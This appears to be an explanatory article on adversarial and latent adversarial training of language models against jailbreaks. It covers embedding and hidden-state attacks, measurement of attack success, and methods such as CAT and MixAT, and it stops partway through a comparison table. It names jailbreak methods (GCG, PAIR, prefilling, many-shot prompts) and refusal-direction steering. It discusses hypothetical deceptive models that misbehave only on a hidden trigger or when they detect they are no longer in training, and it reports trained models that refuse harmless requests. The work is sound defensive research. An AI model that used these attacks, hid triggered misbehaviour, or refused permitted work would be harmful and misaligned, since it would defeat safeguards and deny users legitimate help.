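# Layer-wise adversarial training of language models and when to stop it

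## Background: attacks on language models and training against them

Adversarial training is a method for making a machine-learning model harder to fool. An attacker, usually a program that the developers run themselves, alters the model's inputs or internal states until the model fails. The developers then train the model to behave well despite the alteration. The method comes from image recognition, where tiny changes to a picture can make a network mislabel it. Developers of large language models use it against jailbreaks, which are prompts that draw harmful answers from a model trained to refuse. In the layer-wise form, the attack changes the model's internal states at one or more layers rather than the words of the prompt. Developers repeat the attack and training because each retrained model has weaknesses of its own, so they need a rule for when to stop.

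### From prompt to hidden states

Before a language model processes a prompt, software splits the text into tokens, which are short pieces of text (a word, part of a word, or a punctuation mark) from a fixed vocabulary. A lookup table then replaces each token with its embedding, a list of numbers learned in training.

Nearly all current language models are transformers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the design as an embedding, then a stack of blocks, then an "unembedding" that turns the final numbers into a score for every token that could come next. Each block, or layer, has two parts. Attention moves information between tokens, so that the numbers for "bank" can reflect a "river" earlier in the sentence. A small network called an MLP (multilayer perceptron) works on each token separately. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in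 2020, has 96 layers.

The list of numbers that a layer passes on for a token is the token's hidden state at that layer. He, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*, write the hidden state of token $t$ at layer $l$ as

$$h_t^{l} = h_t^{l-1} + a_t^{l} + m_t^{l}$$

where $a$ is the contribution of the attention part and $m$ that of the MLP. A layer therefore never replaces the old hidden state; it adds to it. The running sum is the residual stream. At any depth it equals the original embedding plus the output of every layer so far, and, as Elhage and colleagues point out, information stays in the stream unless a later layer actively deletes it. For an attacker this is convenient. A change to the hidden state at layer 8 travels on to layer 9 and everything above, both through the sum itself and through whatever the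 later layers compute from it.

### Jailbreaks and the attack success rate

*Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (Casper, Schulze and colleagues, 2024) lists many kinds of jailbreak, including persuasive text, assumed personas, rare languages, encoded prompts, unintelligible strings and ASCII art. Five attacks recur in experiments on adversarial training. Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG) searches for a string of tokens, often gibberish, that makes a chosen harmful reply more probable when added after the request. PAIR (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement) uses a second language model to write a jailbreak and revise it based on the target's answers. Best-of-N sampling sends many altered copies of one request in the hope that one gets through. Prefilling supplies the first words of a compliant answer, which the model then continues. Many-shot prompts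 place many examples of compliance before the real request.

Researchers measure an attack by its attack success rate, which they calculate in two ways. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of 510 harmful behaviours, divides the number of successful attempts by the number of all attempts. *Adversarial Self-Distillation* (Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and Bojchevski, 2026) instead uses the share of requests on which at least one attempt succeeds. The two figures can differ greatly. If an attacker tries each of 100 requests 1,000 times and succeeds exactly once on each, the success rate is 0.1% by attempts and 100% by requests.

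Akhondzadeh and colleagues put 100 undisguised harmful requests to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model from Meta, and sampled 1,000 answers to each. They got at least one harmful answer to 37% of the requests. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues, 2024) reports 8.6% for plain requests to the same model. The difference in sampling probably does not account for the whole gap, because the two teams also used different requests and judges.

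The other weak point is the judge, which decides which answers are harmful. With thousands of answers to grade, the judge is usually software: a list of refusal phrases, a trained classifier, or another language model with grading instructions. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, ran eight such judges on the same answers. For 520 answers that Llama-3-8B-Instruct gave under GCG, the success rate was 1.9% according to the HarmBench classifier, 7.7% according to OpenAI's moderation tool, and 5.0% according to a human annotator. The HarmBench classifier missed 14 answers to requests for misinformation, such as fake news and fake reviews. The moderation tool, which evaluates the answer without the request, flagged refusals because they mentioned bombs.

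Even a single judge can give different success rates depending on the threshold. When Wan and colleagues had a language model grade harm from 1 to 5, the success rate was 4.6% with a threshold of 3 and 1.3% with a threshold of 5. The rate also depends on how success is defined. Mazeika and colleagues count an answer as a success if the model clearly tried to do the harmful thing, even if the malicious code it wrote would not run, because they want to measure the safeguards separately from the model's skill. Sheshadri and colleagues checked some of their results by hand and estimated that, in some cases, most of the successes their automatic judge had found were false positives.

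The measure is still useful for detecting large differences, which hold whichever judge is used. With all eight judges in the comparison by Wan and colleagues, a second attack, which disables refusal inside the network, scored at least 58 percentage points higher than GCG. But differences of two or three points between defences may depend on the judge, and heavily trained models often differ by only that much.

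An attack success rate of zero means only that one particular search, with its budget and random choices, found no successful attack. Akhondzadeh and colleagues say this about their own zero rates for GCG and PAIR. Ruling out every attack within a stated bound requires a certificate, which is a mathematical proof and much harder to obtain.

### The min-max objective

The standard formula for adversarial training comes from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, a study of image classifiers:

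$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

Here $x$ is an input, $y$ the correct answer and $\theta$ the model's weights. The loss $L$ grows as the model's output gets worse. The attacker's change is $\delta$, and $S$ is the set of changes the attacker may make, typically all those no larger than a perturbation bound $\epsilon$. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ denotes the average over the data.

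The maximum in the formula is the inner attack, which holds the weights fixed and searches for the change that increases the loss most. The minimum is the outer update, which adjusts the weights to reduce the loss under that change. In practice, the program attacks a batch of examples, takes one training step on the attacked versions, and then repeats both steps on the next batch with the updated model.

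If the inner maximum were computed exactly and was small for some input, no allowed change could fool the model on that input. For a network of any substantial size, though, training can only use the worst change that a search finds. Mądry and colleagues checked how good their search was by restarting it from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers, which suggests that other gradient-based searches would not do much better. They noted that isolated points with much higher loss could still exist. Under the strongest attacks they tried, their best networks were still more than 89% accurate on handwritten digits and 46% accurate on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs.

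### One step of projected gradient descent

The search method is projected gradient descent (PGD). Each step follows the gradient, then brings the change back inside the bound. The gradient gives, for each number in the input, how fast the loss rises as that number increases.

Suppose the input is two numbers, (2, 1), the gradient there is (3, 4), and the change to the input can have a length of at most 0.5. With a step size of 0.2, the first move changes the input by (0.6, 0.8), which has a length of √(0.36 + 0.64) = 1, twice the limit. The second move, the projection, halves the change to (0.3, 0.4), so the attacked input is (2.3, 1.4). Based on the gradient alone, the estimated increase in loss is 3 × 0.3 + 4 × 0.4 = 2.5, the largest possible for a change of length 0.5.

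But the gradient is different at the new point, so one step is rarely enough. Suppose the gradient there is (1.5, 0). The next step adds (0.3, 0), which makes the total change (0.6, 0.4), with a length of about 0.72. The projection shrinks it to roughly (0.42, 0.28). The change is as long as before, but the first number now makes up more of it.

Mądry and colleagues used a variant that keeps only the sign of each slope and caps each number separately. Attacks on hidden states commonly limit the overall length instead, as in the example. The arithmetic is the same with thousands of numbers per token.

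### Why text is expensive to attack

The formula also applies to jailbreaks, with some changes. In Akhondzadeh and colleagues' version, $x$ is a harmful request, the inner attack picks a reworded or extended prompt with the same intent, and training minimizes the probability that the model complies. One difficulty is defining which changes are allowed. Slightly changing the pixels plainly leaves a picture the same, but a harmful request has countless paraphrases and no natural $\epsilon$ to bound them.

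The other difficulty is that PGD needs an input it can change by small amounts. A prompt can contain "bomb" or "bond" but nothing in between. Casper and colleagues note that gradient methods cannot generate text attacks directly because tokenization is not differentiable. A program can compute the gradient for a token's embedding and shift the embedding accordingly, but the result will almost never match the embedding of a token that a user could type.

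A text attack must choose among whole tokens. In *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024) note that the number of possible choices grows exponentially with the length of the added string. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁰ strings of 20 tokens. GCG uses gradients only to suggest promising token swaps, and must then run the model on many candidates to find out which help.

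Generating attacks with GCG is slow. Mazeika and colleagues needed 20 minutes on an A100, a data-centre processor, to produce a single GCG prompt against a model with 7 billion parameters. At that speed, fresh attacks on 180 requests would occupy the processor for 60 hours, and the next weight update would make them out of date. R2D2, the adversarial training method that the same team built on GCG, runs only five GCG steps per update, on prompts that it keeps and reuses. Even so, Xhonneux and colleagues count 2,565 forward passes and 5 backward passes through the model for each attacked example. Their own attack, which runs PGD on the embeddings, needs 10 of each, or about 128 times fewer passes in total.

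Embeddings and hidden states are lists of real numbers, so PGD works on them as it does on pixels. Latent adversarial training therefore uses an inner attack that perturbs a hidden state. This attack requires relatively little computation, but He et al., who worked with language models used as classifiers, estimate that eight PGD steps still take up about two-thirds of the computation in such training.

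### Two senses of "layer-wise"

Researchers have trained networks "layer-wise" in two different ways. For large language models, the term means attacking several layers within the same training step. For example, Sheshadri and colleagues perturb the residual stream at layers 8, 16, 24 and 30. The inner attack optimises the four perturbations jointly, each within its own bound, and the outer update trains the model with all four in place.

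The other sense is sequential and comes from work on small image classifiers. Training begins with an attack on the input. The first layer's weights are then frozen, the attack moves to the hidden state that layer produces, and only the layers above it keep learning. The same steps then repeat for the second layer, and so on up the network.

A sequential schedule ends after the network's last layer, but training against attacks on several layers at once has no set end point. Developers can put the same four layers through another training step, or another round of fresh attacks, for as long as they are willing to pay for it.

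## Why attack a hidden layer instead of the prompt

Attacking hidden states takes less computation than attacking text, but chatbot users can attack only with text, so training against hidden-state attacks is worthwhile only if it also helps against prompts. It might, because there are far too many possible prompts to search, and hidden states are thought to represent the concepts in a prompt more compactly than its words do. A failure that is hard to trigger with words may therefore be easy to trigger by changing a hidden state. Training the model to withstand such changes may fix failures that nobody has found.

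### Many prompts, fewer concepts

Testers can try only a tiny share of the possible prompts, so the worst behaviour they find is a lower bound on the worst the model can do, as Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) note in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*. In the talk *Generalized Adversarial Training and Testing*, Casper (2024) gives the example of Gray Swan AI's Cygnet model, which was unusually hard to jailbreak. Within about a day of its release, testers had found simple prompts that got it to give instructions for making Molotov cocktails.

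Researchers check the claim about compact concepts by estimating the intrinsic dimension of hidden states, which is the number of independent directions in which they vary. Points on a flat sheet of paper have an intrinsic dimension of two, even though locating each point in the room takes three numbers. *What Makes Linguistic Representations Good Models of High-Level Visual Perception* (2026) summarises earlier work that found this dimension to be much lower in language models than the count of numbers in a hidden state. *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the dimension falls in the middle layers while a model solves school maths problems. At a similar depth, the hidden states for two vocabularies with no tokens in common become more alike if the same rule governs both.

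*On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026), however, reports that hidden states capture meaning poorly around the depth where they are most compressed, and that the exact wording of the text still influences them strongly there. A deeper layer is therefore not necessarily more abstract, so the argument for latent attacks may hold at only some layers.

### Hidden weaknesses in image classifiers

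The first evidence came from image recognition. In *Harnessing the Vulnerability of Latent Layers in Adversarially Trained Models*, Kumari, Singh and colleagues (2019) attacked the inner layers of classifiers already trained with Mądry and colleagues' adversarial method. They scaled the perturbation bound at each layer to the average change that attacked images cause there. The classifiers withstood attacks on the image much better than attacks on their hidden states. Robustness generally fell with depth, then partly recovered in the last layers. A likely reason is that altering an image can produce only some of the possible changes at a later layer, whereas attacking the layer directly can change its hidden state in any direction.

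Kumari and colleagues also tried to exploit the weakness in the hidden layers by altering the input image. They computed a harmful change to a hidden state, then searched for a slightly altered image that would produce it. On CIFAR-10, the classifier still labelled 47.46% of these images correctly, compared with 47.41% under ordinary PGD. On handwritten digits, the new attack was a little stronger than PGD, leaving 90.78% correct instead of 92.52%. Their image attacks apparently could not exploit most of the weakness in the hidden layers.

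Training against hidden-layer attacks still helped. Kumari and colleagues gave the CIFAR-10 classifier two more passes through the training images, attacking both the image and one hidden layer. Its accuracy under PGD was then 53.84%, compared with 47.12% after the same amount of extra training against image attacks alone. Replacing the hidden-layer attack with random noise gave 46.99%, so noise alone did not explain the gain. These results are for the best layer, but attacking one of four layers at random in each step did almost as well, at 53.50%.

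Accuracy on clean images rose from 87.27% to 87.80% for CIFAR-10 but fell from 91.83% to 89.86% for Restricted ImageNet, a set of photographs in nine broad classes. The main test attacked images with PGD, which was also used in training. The experiment therefore supports using latent attacks to strengthen a known defence, but offers little evidence about unforeseen kinds of failure.

### Failures that no prompt search can find

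AI safety researchers came to the idea through a different concern, that a model might behave well throughout training and badly afterwards. Hubinger (2019), in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, describes a model that misbehaves only when its input contains the prime factors of RSA-2048, a large number that nobody had publicly factored at the time. The model can check the factors with one multiplication, but an attacker trying to trigger the failure in a test would first have to find them. If someone published the factors years later, the model could fail in use.

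Hubinger built on the AI researcher Paul Christiano's proposal to make the attacker's task easier. The attacker would only have to describe a kind of situation in which the model misbehaves, not produce the actual input. Christiano wanted the attacker to be able to find such a description easily if the model has a failure, and he wanted the model to still be able to behave well under all such descriptions.

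*Latent Adversarial Training* (Jermyn, 2022) applied this approach to hidden states. A program called the Surgeon edits the hidden states of the model, called the Agent. An edit might add 5 to one of the numbers. The Surgeon searches for the edits that increase the loss most, and training then updates the Agent to behave well despite them. The Surgeon can expose the RSA-2048 failure without the factors. If one number inside the network records whether the factors have appeared, the Surgeon can change that number directly.

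Language models contain something like a switch for refusal. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, tested this with steering, which adds the same vector to the hidden state of every token. Subtracting a "refusal direction" this way made six ordinary chat models comply with 98% to 100% of 572 harmful requests, counting a response as compliant if it contained no refusal phrases.

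Attacks on hidden states may also be powerful partly because they let the attacker control more information, whether or not the network contains a simple switch. In *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*, Fort (2023) found that changing the hidden states of a single token could dictate up to about 100 of the tokens that followed. But each bit the attacker controlled had a similar effect whether it was in a hidden state or in a token. Choosing one token from a vocabulary of 32,000 gives an attacker about 15 bits, while a hidden state contains thousands of numbers.

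The training would be useless if the Surgeon could change too much. Jermyn notes that a Surgeon that can edit the final layer freely can make any model print the word "kill", and no training could prevent it. Jermyn suggests keeping the Surgeon away from the last few layers, letting it change perhaps 10% of the numbers in a layer, and limiting the size of each change.

Those limits can also cause the attack to miss a failure. A reader of Jermyn's post pointed out that the number recording the RSA-2048 factors might jump from near zero to a very large value, which a small edit could not imitate. The reader proposed a total budget that the Surgeon could spend on one large change or many small ones. A limit on the overall length of a perturbation works in much this way, but the attack still cannot trigger a failure that requires a change larger than the whole budget.

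Jermyn also considers the objection that a model's computation may be so obscure, or effectively encrypted, that the Surgeon finds no edit that reliably changes the behaviour. Jermyn thinks this unlikely for a model that is not deceptive, because researchers have found recognisable concepts inside many kinds of network. For deceptive models, Jermyn proposes starting early. Deception would probably begin as a simple detector of training conditions connected to a switch, and the Surgeon could find the switch before the model developed a more obscure structure. Jermyn does not expect the method to fix a model that is already robustly deceptive.

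Another reader pointed out that this reply depends on deception developing gradually. A third asked whether the training might make the switch harder to find, since the model is not penalized for a switch that the Surgeon cannot find. Jermyn agreed that there would be some pressure in that direction but hoped that the model would become robust instead. That hope rests on intuition, and developers have mostly not followed the advice to start early. Kumari and colleagues, and later Casper and colleagues, applied latent attacks to models that had already finished their main training.

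### A toy case with one hidden number

A very small model helps show which failures a latent attack can reach. Suppose the lower layers turn each prompt into one number, and the upper layers turn that number into an answer. There are only three prompts: a plainly worded harmful request, which produces 0, a harmless question, which produces 3, and a jailbreak, which produces 5. Before training, the model refuses at 0 and answers at 3, as it should, but it gives harmful answers at 5 and at every value from 0.8 to 1.

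The developers train on the plain request with a perturbation bound of 1, so the inner attack searches from −1 to 1. Suppose also that training changes the model's answers only within that range.

| Hidden value | Prompt that produces it | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Plain harmful request | Refuses | Refuses |
| 0.8 to 1 | None | Gives a harmful answer | Refuses |
| 3 | Harmless question | Answers | Answers |
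| 5 | Jailbreak | Gives a harmful answer | Gives a harmful answer |

The training repairs the failure near 1, which no user could have triggered, but it misses the jailbreak, even though trying all three prompts would have revealed it. Increasing the bound to 5 would bring the jailbreak within range, but the model would then have to refuse at every value from −5 to 5. It would therefore over-refuse, because the harmless question lies at 3.

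If the model refuses at every hidden value from −1 to 1, it refuses every prompt whose hidden value falls in that range. Proving that it refuses at every value requires a certificate. The guarantee doesn't cover prompts outside the range, and a failure at some value inside it is not evidence that any prompt produces that value.

For a real language model, robustness to a hidden-layer attack guarantees even less about robustness to prompt attacks. The hidden-layer attack changes the hidden states of the tokens already in the prompt. A jailbreak that adds 20 tokens also adds 20 hidden states, which the later layers can read. The longer prompt is therefore outside the set of changes that the attack searched, no matter how little the original tokens' hidden states change.

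Training may still help beyond the bound, because the same weights in a real network process every hidden state. An update that removes the failure near 1 may also change the answer at 5, especially if both failures have a common cause. The update may also change the lower layers so that the jailbreak produces a value at which the model refuses. The case for latent attacks depends on effects like these, and only experiments can show how often they occur.

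In the 2024 talk, Casper compares the approach to designing a building for five times its maximum load. The comparison only partly fits, because a floor that can hold five tonnes can also hold one, but a model that withstands every change of size 1 to one prompt's hidden state can still fail on another prompt whose hidden state is 5 away.

### Casper and colleagues' experiments

Casper and colleagues tested whether latent adversarial training protects models against attacks that were absent from training. In their threat model, the attacker has no access to hidden states. The researchers perturb hidden states only during training, to make models robust to inputs that developers did not foresee.

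They split the network at the attacked layer. The function $f$, with weights $\theta_1$, turns an input $x_i$ into a hidden state, and $g$, with weights $\theta_2$, turns the hidden state into an output. Untargeted latent adversarial training then solves

$$\min_{\theta_1,\theta_2}\; \sum_i \; \max_{\|\delta_i\|_p \le \epsilon} L\big(g_{\theta_2}(f_{\theta_1}(x_i)+\delta_i),\, y_i\big)$$

where $y_i$ is the correct output and $\|\delta_i\|_p$ is the size of the perturbation by a chosen measure of length. The formula differs from Mądry and colleagues' in where $\delta_i$ enters: after $f$ instead of before it. The inner attack has no particular bad output in view and pushes only away from the good one, so the developers need no examples of the failure they hope to prevent. Sheshadri and colleagues later used targeted attacks, which push towards a chosen harmful answer.

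Casper and colleagues found the perturbations with PGD and clipped the altered hidden states to the range of values in the current batch, to keep them out of irrelevant regions. They also tried scaling the perturbation to how much each number in the hidden state usually varies, but this made no clear difference.

The researchers compared latent adversarial training with ordinary adversarial training and with random noise of the same size in the hidden layer. Ordinary training attacked the pixels of images and the embeddings of text. They trained each kind of model with several perturbation bounds and saved copies along the way. The copies that no other copy beat on both clean performance and robustness form the Pareto frontier, and the area under it measures how good the available compromises are.

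In the image experiment, Casper and colleagues used ResNet-50, a standard classifier, on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They tested it against 18 kinds of image attack that they had kept out of training. Every model on the frontier came from latent training, which increased the area under the frontier by 68% more than pixel-level training did. However, the baseline was weak, because most copies from pixel-level training were less robust to the held-out attacks than the original classifier. It is also odd that the perturbed layer was close to the output, just before the final pooling and classification steps, because Jermyn had advised against intervening there.

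In the text-classification experiment, Casper and colleagues trained DeBERTa-v3-large to recognise descriptions of people being injured. They perturbed layer 3 of its 24 layers and tested it on misleading passages that people had written for an earlier study. Latent training increased the area under the frontier by only 1.1% more than embedding-level training. It did best where clean performance and robustness were most evenly balanced, but it did not beat embedding-level training everywhere. They also chose the layer by trying many and comparing clean and robust scores, which gives latent training an advantage that could matter when the margin is this small.

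For text generation, Casper and colleagues used Llama-2-7B-chat, an open-weight model from Meta, and perturbed layer 4 of 32. They first trained it on 10,000 desirable and 10,000 undesirable examples, then on 10,000 desirable examples under each of the three methods. They measured how well the model forgot the undesirable text while remaining good at the desirable text. Latent training did better than embedding-level training throughout on one dataset, BeaverTails, but all the methods offered nearly the same trade-off on the other. They did not test any jailbreaks. In all three experiments they also implanted backdoors (hidden triggers for bad behaviour), and the results of trying to remove them from the text generator were mixed.

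The results support the practical claim best for images and only weakly for language. They do not establish the compact-concepts explanation, since the best layers for text were early, well before the middle layers where other researchers found abstract rules. Casper and colleagues found latent training less predictable than ordinary adversarial training and harder to configure. It was sensitive to the choice of layer, and they had no principled way to set the perturbation bound.

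### Later tests with prompt attacks

Che and colleagues tested whether models that are more vulnerable to latent attacks are also more vulnerable to prompt attacks. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to forget hazardous biology in eight ways, saving copies during training. With one model from another team, this gave them 65 models. They tried to recover the knowledge with five prompt attacks and with attacks on the model itself, including a perturbation at layer 5.

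Models that revealed more forgotten knowledge under the latent attack also tended to reveal more under the best prompt attack. The link was weaker for an attack that the UK AI Security Institute had kept from most of the team. Che and colleagues also tested nine models that developers had fine-tuned from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, nearly all to refuse harmful requests. They found no clear correlation between the success of latent attacks and standard prompt attacks on these models, but nine is a small sample. A successful latent attack can therefore be a useful warning that a model is vulnerable to prompt attacks, but the evidence is better for forgotten knowledge than for refusal. Even when the two weaknesses are correlated, repairing one may not repair the other.

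Mishra and colleagues proved that a steered hidden state has probability zero of exactly matching one that a prompt could produce. A model that accepts prompts up to a fixed length can receive only finitely many, so prompts can produce only finitely many points in the continuous space of hidden states. Their work builds on *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025), which proves that two different prompts almost surely produce different hidden states.

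Experiments suggest that prompts and steering can produce the same failure in different ways. A small Llama model often complied with a harmful request when 32 or 64 examples of compliance came before it. Yet its hidden states were further from the steered states than they had been without the examples.

They also tested a version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct trained with latent adversarial training. Forcing the answer to begin with "Here" made the original model comply with 92.8% of the 572 harmful requests, and the latent-trained version with none. Steering still succeeded on 91% of requests to the latent-trained version, compared with 99% for the original. Training on hidden states had stopped this one prompt attack but had not made the hidden states secure, which fits the threat model that Casper and colleagues chose.

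The proof concerns exact matches between steered states and states that real prompts produce. Training within a bound does not require an exact match. For it to work, the states that harmful prompts produce must fall within the searched region, or the repair must carry over to states outside it. Mishra and colleagues leave open how close a steered state can come to one that a real prompt produces.

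## Training against perturbed word embeddings

Token embeddings are the first numbers inside a language model that an attacker can change by small amounts. Researchers trained models against perturbed embeddings for years before anyone used this training to prevent jailbreaks, and at first they did not expect it to stop real attackers.

### Early use to improve accuracy

Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016), in *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*, perturbed the word embeddings of a small recurrent network to reduce overfitting. They wrote that the method was no longer intended as a defence, because a perturbed embedding matches no word and an attacker presumably has no access to the embedding layer. They also rescaled the embeddings to a standard size, because the network could otherwise have made the perturbations negligible by learning very large embeddings.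 On film reviews, the best version of the method cut the error rate from 7.39% to 5.91%.

Three later methods applied the idea to transformers such as BERT, again mainly to improve accuracy on tasks like classification:

- Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2019), in *FreeLB*, used the fact that each step of the inner attack also gives a gradient for the model's weights at almost no extra cost. They averaged these gradients and updated the weights once. The average score of BERT-base on GLUE, a set of nine language tasks, rose from 78.3 to 79.4.
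- Jiang, He and colleagues (2019), in *SMART*, penalised the model when its output for perturbed embeddings differed from its output for the original ones. They also kept each update close to the previous model. Accuracy on MNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, rose from 84.5% to 85.6%.
- Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Training for Large Neural Language Models*, introduced ALUM, which uses a similar penalty during pre-training as well. On a question-answering test, BERT scored 90.8 with ALUM and 89.6 after ordinary training of about the same duration.

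Adversarial training improved the accuracy of language models. Zhu and colleagues point out that it had usually made image classifiers less accurate on clean images, by as much as 10% on CIFAR-10.

### CAT and CAPO

Xhonneux and colleagues returned to the original purpose of adversarial training and asked whether robustness to embedding attacks would protect chat models from jailbreaks. In their first method, continuous adversarial training (CAT), each training example has a harmful request $x$, a harmful answer $\hat y$ and a safe answer $y$, which is always "Sorry, I can't do that." The attack takes ten PGD steps to find a perturbation $\delta$ that makes the harmful answer more likely. The perturbation may move each token's embedding by at most 5% to 10% of the average embedding length, depending on the model.

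The outer update then minimises

$$-\log f_\theta(y\mid x+\delta)\;+\;\log f_\theta(\hat y\mid x+\delta)\;-\;\log f_\theta(y_u\mid x_u)$$

where $f_\theta$ is the probability that the model gives to an answer. The first term pulls the model towards refusal and the second pushes it away from compliance. The third uses ordinary questions $x_u$ and answers $y_u$ from UltraChat, a set of chat conversations, to keep the model useful. Without such a term, the model may learn to refuse everything. Xhonneux and colleagues also put a cut-off on each of the first two terms, because the model could otherwise keep reducing the loss by making the harmful answer ever less likely.

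Their second method, continuous adversarial preference optimisation (CAPO), needs no utility data. It adapts a standard way of training models on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and minimises

$$\Big(h-\frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2,\qquad h=\log\frac{f_\theta(y\mid x+\delta)}{f_{\theta_0}(y\mid x)}-\log\frac{f_\theta(\hat y\mid x+\delta)}{f_{\theta_0}(\hat y\mid x)}$$

Here $\theta_0$ is the original model, which receives the request without the perturbation. $h$ measures how much more strongly the trained model prefers refusal under attack than the original did without one. If $\beta$ is 0.25, the target for $h$ is 2, which means the trained model's ratio of refusal to compliance under attack should be $e^2$, or about 7.4, times the original's ratio without one. The loss rises again if $h$ overshoots the target, which discourages the model from drifting far from the original.

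Xhonneux and colleagues tested the trained models with text attacks on 40 harmful requests. For Mistral-7B, GCG succeeded on 87.5% of requests before training, 17.5% after CAT and 20% after CAPO. PAIR, which rewrites the whole prompt, succeeded on 90% before training, 77.5% after CAT and 7.5% after CAPO. For Phi-3-mini, a smaller model from Microsoft, CAT left PAIR's success rate unchanged at 40%, while CAPO reduced the rates for all three attacks in the main test to zero. The embedding attack was essential, since fine-tuning a third model, Gemma, with the CAPO loss but without the attack did not make it more robust.

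The estimated saving in computation depends on how it is measured. Xhonneux and colleagues calculate that R2D2's full training takes at least 299 times as many passes through the model as their methods. *MixAT* (Dékány, Balauca and colleagues, 2025) compares costs in money, estimating $192 for R2D2 and $20 for CAT on Zephyr-7B, a difference of about ten times.

The two teams also got opposite results on whether CAT or R2D2 protects better against PAIR. Xhonneux and colleagues report that PAIR succeeded on 10% of requests to Zephyr after CAT and 40% after R2D2. Dékány and colleagues tested the public releases of both models and found 42.5% for CAT and 7.5% for R2D2. Each team used only 40 requests, but sampling error is unlikely to explain the reversal. The attack's settings or the judge may have differed.

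CAT also makes models refuse harmless requests, although some tests don't detect this. Xhonneux and colleagues noticed that the harmful requests in the training data were mostly commands such as "Tell me". The R2D2 model had learned to refuse that phrasing, so it refused "Tell me a story" but explained how to build a bomb when asked politely. Xhonneux and colleagues therefore wrote 40 harmless requests in the same style. In Dékány and colleagues' tests, the released CAT version of Zephyr answered 97.5% of these. But it answered only 50.8% of the harmless requests in XSTest, a larger set designed to detect over-refusal, compared with 98.8% for the original model.

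### Why the protection can carry over to real prompts

Zhu and colleagues note that an attacker who can change embeddings is strictly stronger than one who can only change text, because some changes to embeddings are impossible in text. This does not explain the protection in CAT, where the allowed changes do not include everything a text attacker can do. A change of 5% to 10% of an embedding's length is usually too small to turn one token into another. The protection must therefore extend beyond the region that the attack searched, as with hidden-layer attacks.

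In *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, Fu and Wang (2026) prove a version of this for a much simpler model, with a trainable embedding matrix and one attention layer without the usual nonlinearity. Each prompt contains $N$ worked examples of a linear rule, such as "multiply the first number by 2 and the second by 3, then add", followed by a question. The model must infer the rule from the examples and use it to answer the question.

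In training, the attacker may move the embedding of each example by at most $\epsilon$. In testing, the attacker changes the inputs themselves, moving each of the last $M$ examples by at most $\rho$. This stands in for a jailbreak string at the end of a prompt. Fu and Wang show that the expected error under the test attack is at most

$$O\!\left(\frac{(1+M\rho^2/N^2)\,\sum_i \sigma_i^4}{\sigma_{\min}^4+\epsilon^4}\right)+O(1)$$

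where $O$ leaves out constant factors. The $\sigma_i$ are the singular values of the embedding matrix, which measure how much it stretches or shrinks inputs in different directions, and $\sigma_{\min}$ is the smallest. The training bound $\epsilon$ appears only in the denominator, so a larger $\epsilon$ lowers the limit on the error.

This happens because training against larger embedding changes makes the model less sensitive to the examples. An altered input can affect the answer only through its embedding, so it also has less effect. The same formula for the trained model implies that as $\epsilon$ grows without limit, the model's answer approaches zero for every prompt. In that limit, no attack can change the answer, but the model is useless.

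The bound also depends on the fourth power of $\epsilon$. If $\sigma_{\min}$ is 1 and the singular values stay fixed, an $\epsilon$ of 1 halves the first term, while an $\epsilon$ of 0.1 reduces it by only 0.01%. Lowering an upper bound does not guarantee a lower error. Fu and Wang also solve a simplified training problem, whose loss is an upper bound on the real loss. The largest gap between theory and practice is that their test attack moves existing inputs by small amounts, whereas a jailbreak replaces or adds whole tokens. The theorem makes the carry-over plausible but does not predict how much protection a real model will gain.

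Fu and Wang also used the theorem to modify CAT. Their version, ER-CAT, penalises differences among the singular values, since the bound is lowest when none is very large or very small. On Llama-2-7B, GCG succeeded in 15.6% of attempts after ER-CAT and 23.6% after CAT, and the quality of ordinary answers was almost the same. On Vicuna-7B, ER-CAT preserved much more quality than CAT but was slightly less robust. On a Llama 3 model, quality fell and robustness did not consistently improve.

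These results weakly support the theory. Fu and Wang gave the safety terms a weight of 0.1 in ER-CAT and 0.5 in CAT, and this difference alone could explain why some models stayed more useful. Making the new penalty up to five times stronger also had no consistent effect.

Xhonneux and colleagues provide more direct evidence by comparing how well Gemma models trained with CAPO withstood embedding attacks and GCG. The correlation was 0.99, but the reported p-value of 0.0075 matches a sample of only four models. Those models also differed mainly in the size of $\epsilon$. The result supports the idea that stronger embedding training helps against GCG, but does not show that it helps against rewritten prompts.

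### MixAT: starting from rewritten requests

CAT searches only around the plain wording of a harmful request, which may be why PAIR still succeeds so often. Dékány and colleagues' method, MixAT, first rewrites the request with one of 40 persuasion strategies and then perturbs the embeddings of the new text. If $R(x)$ is the set of rewritten versions of $x$, the attack searches

$$\{\,x'+\delta \;:\; x'\in R(x),\ \|\delta\|_2\le\epsilon\,\}$$

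By default, half of the training batches use rewritten requests and half use plain ones.

To measure the gain, Dékány and colleagues counted a request as broken if at least one of several attacks, including PAIR and GCG, succeeded on it. The table gives the share of 40 harmful requests that were broken and the share of harmless XSTest requests that the models answered. The team trained the CAT models itself.

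| Model | Broken after CAT | Broken after MixAT | Harmless answered after CAT | Harmless answered after MixAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
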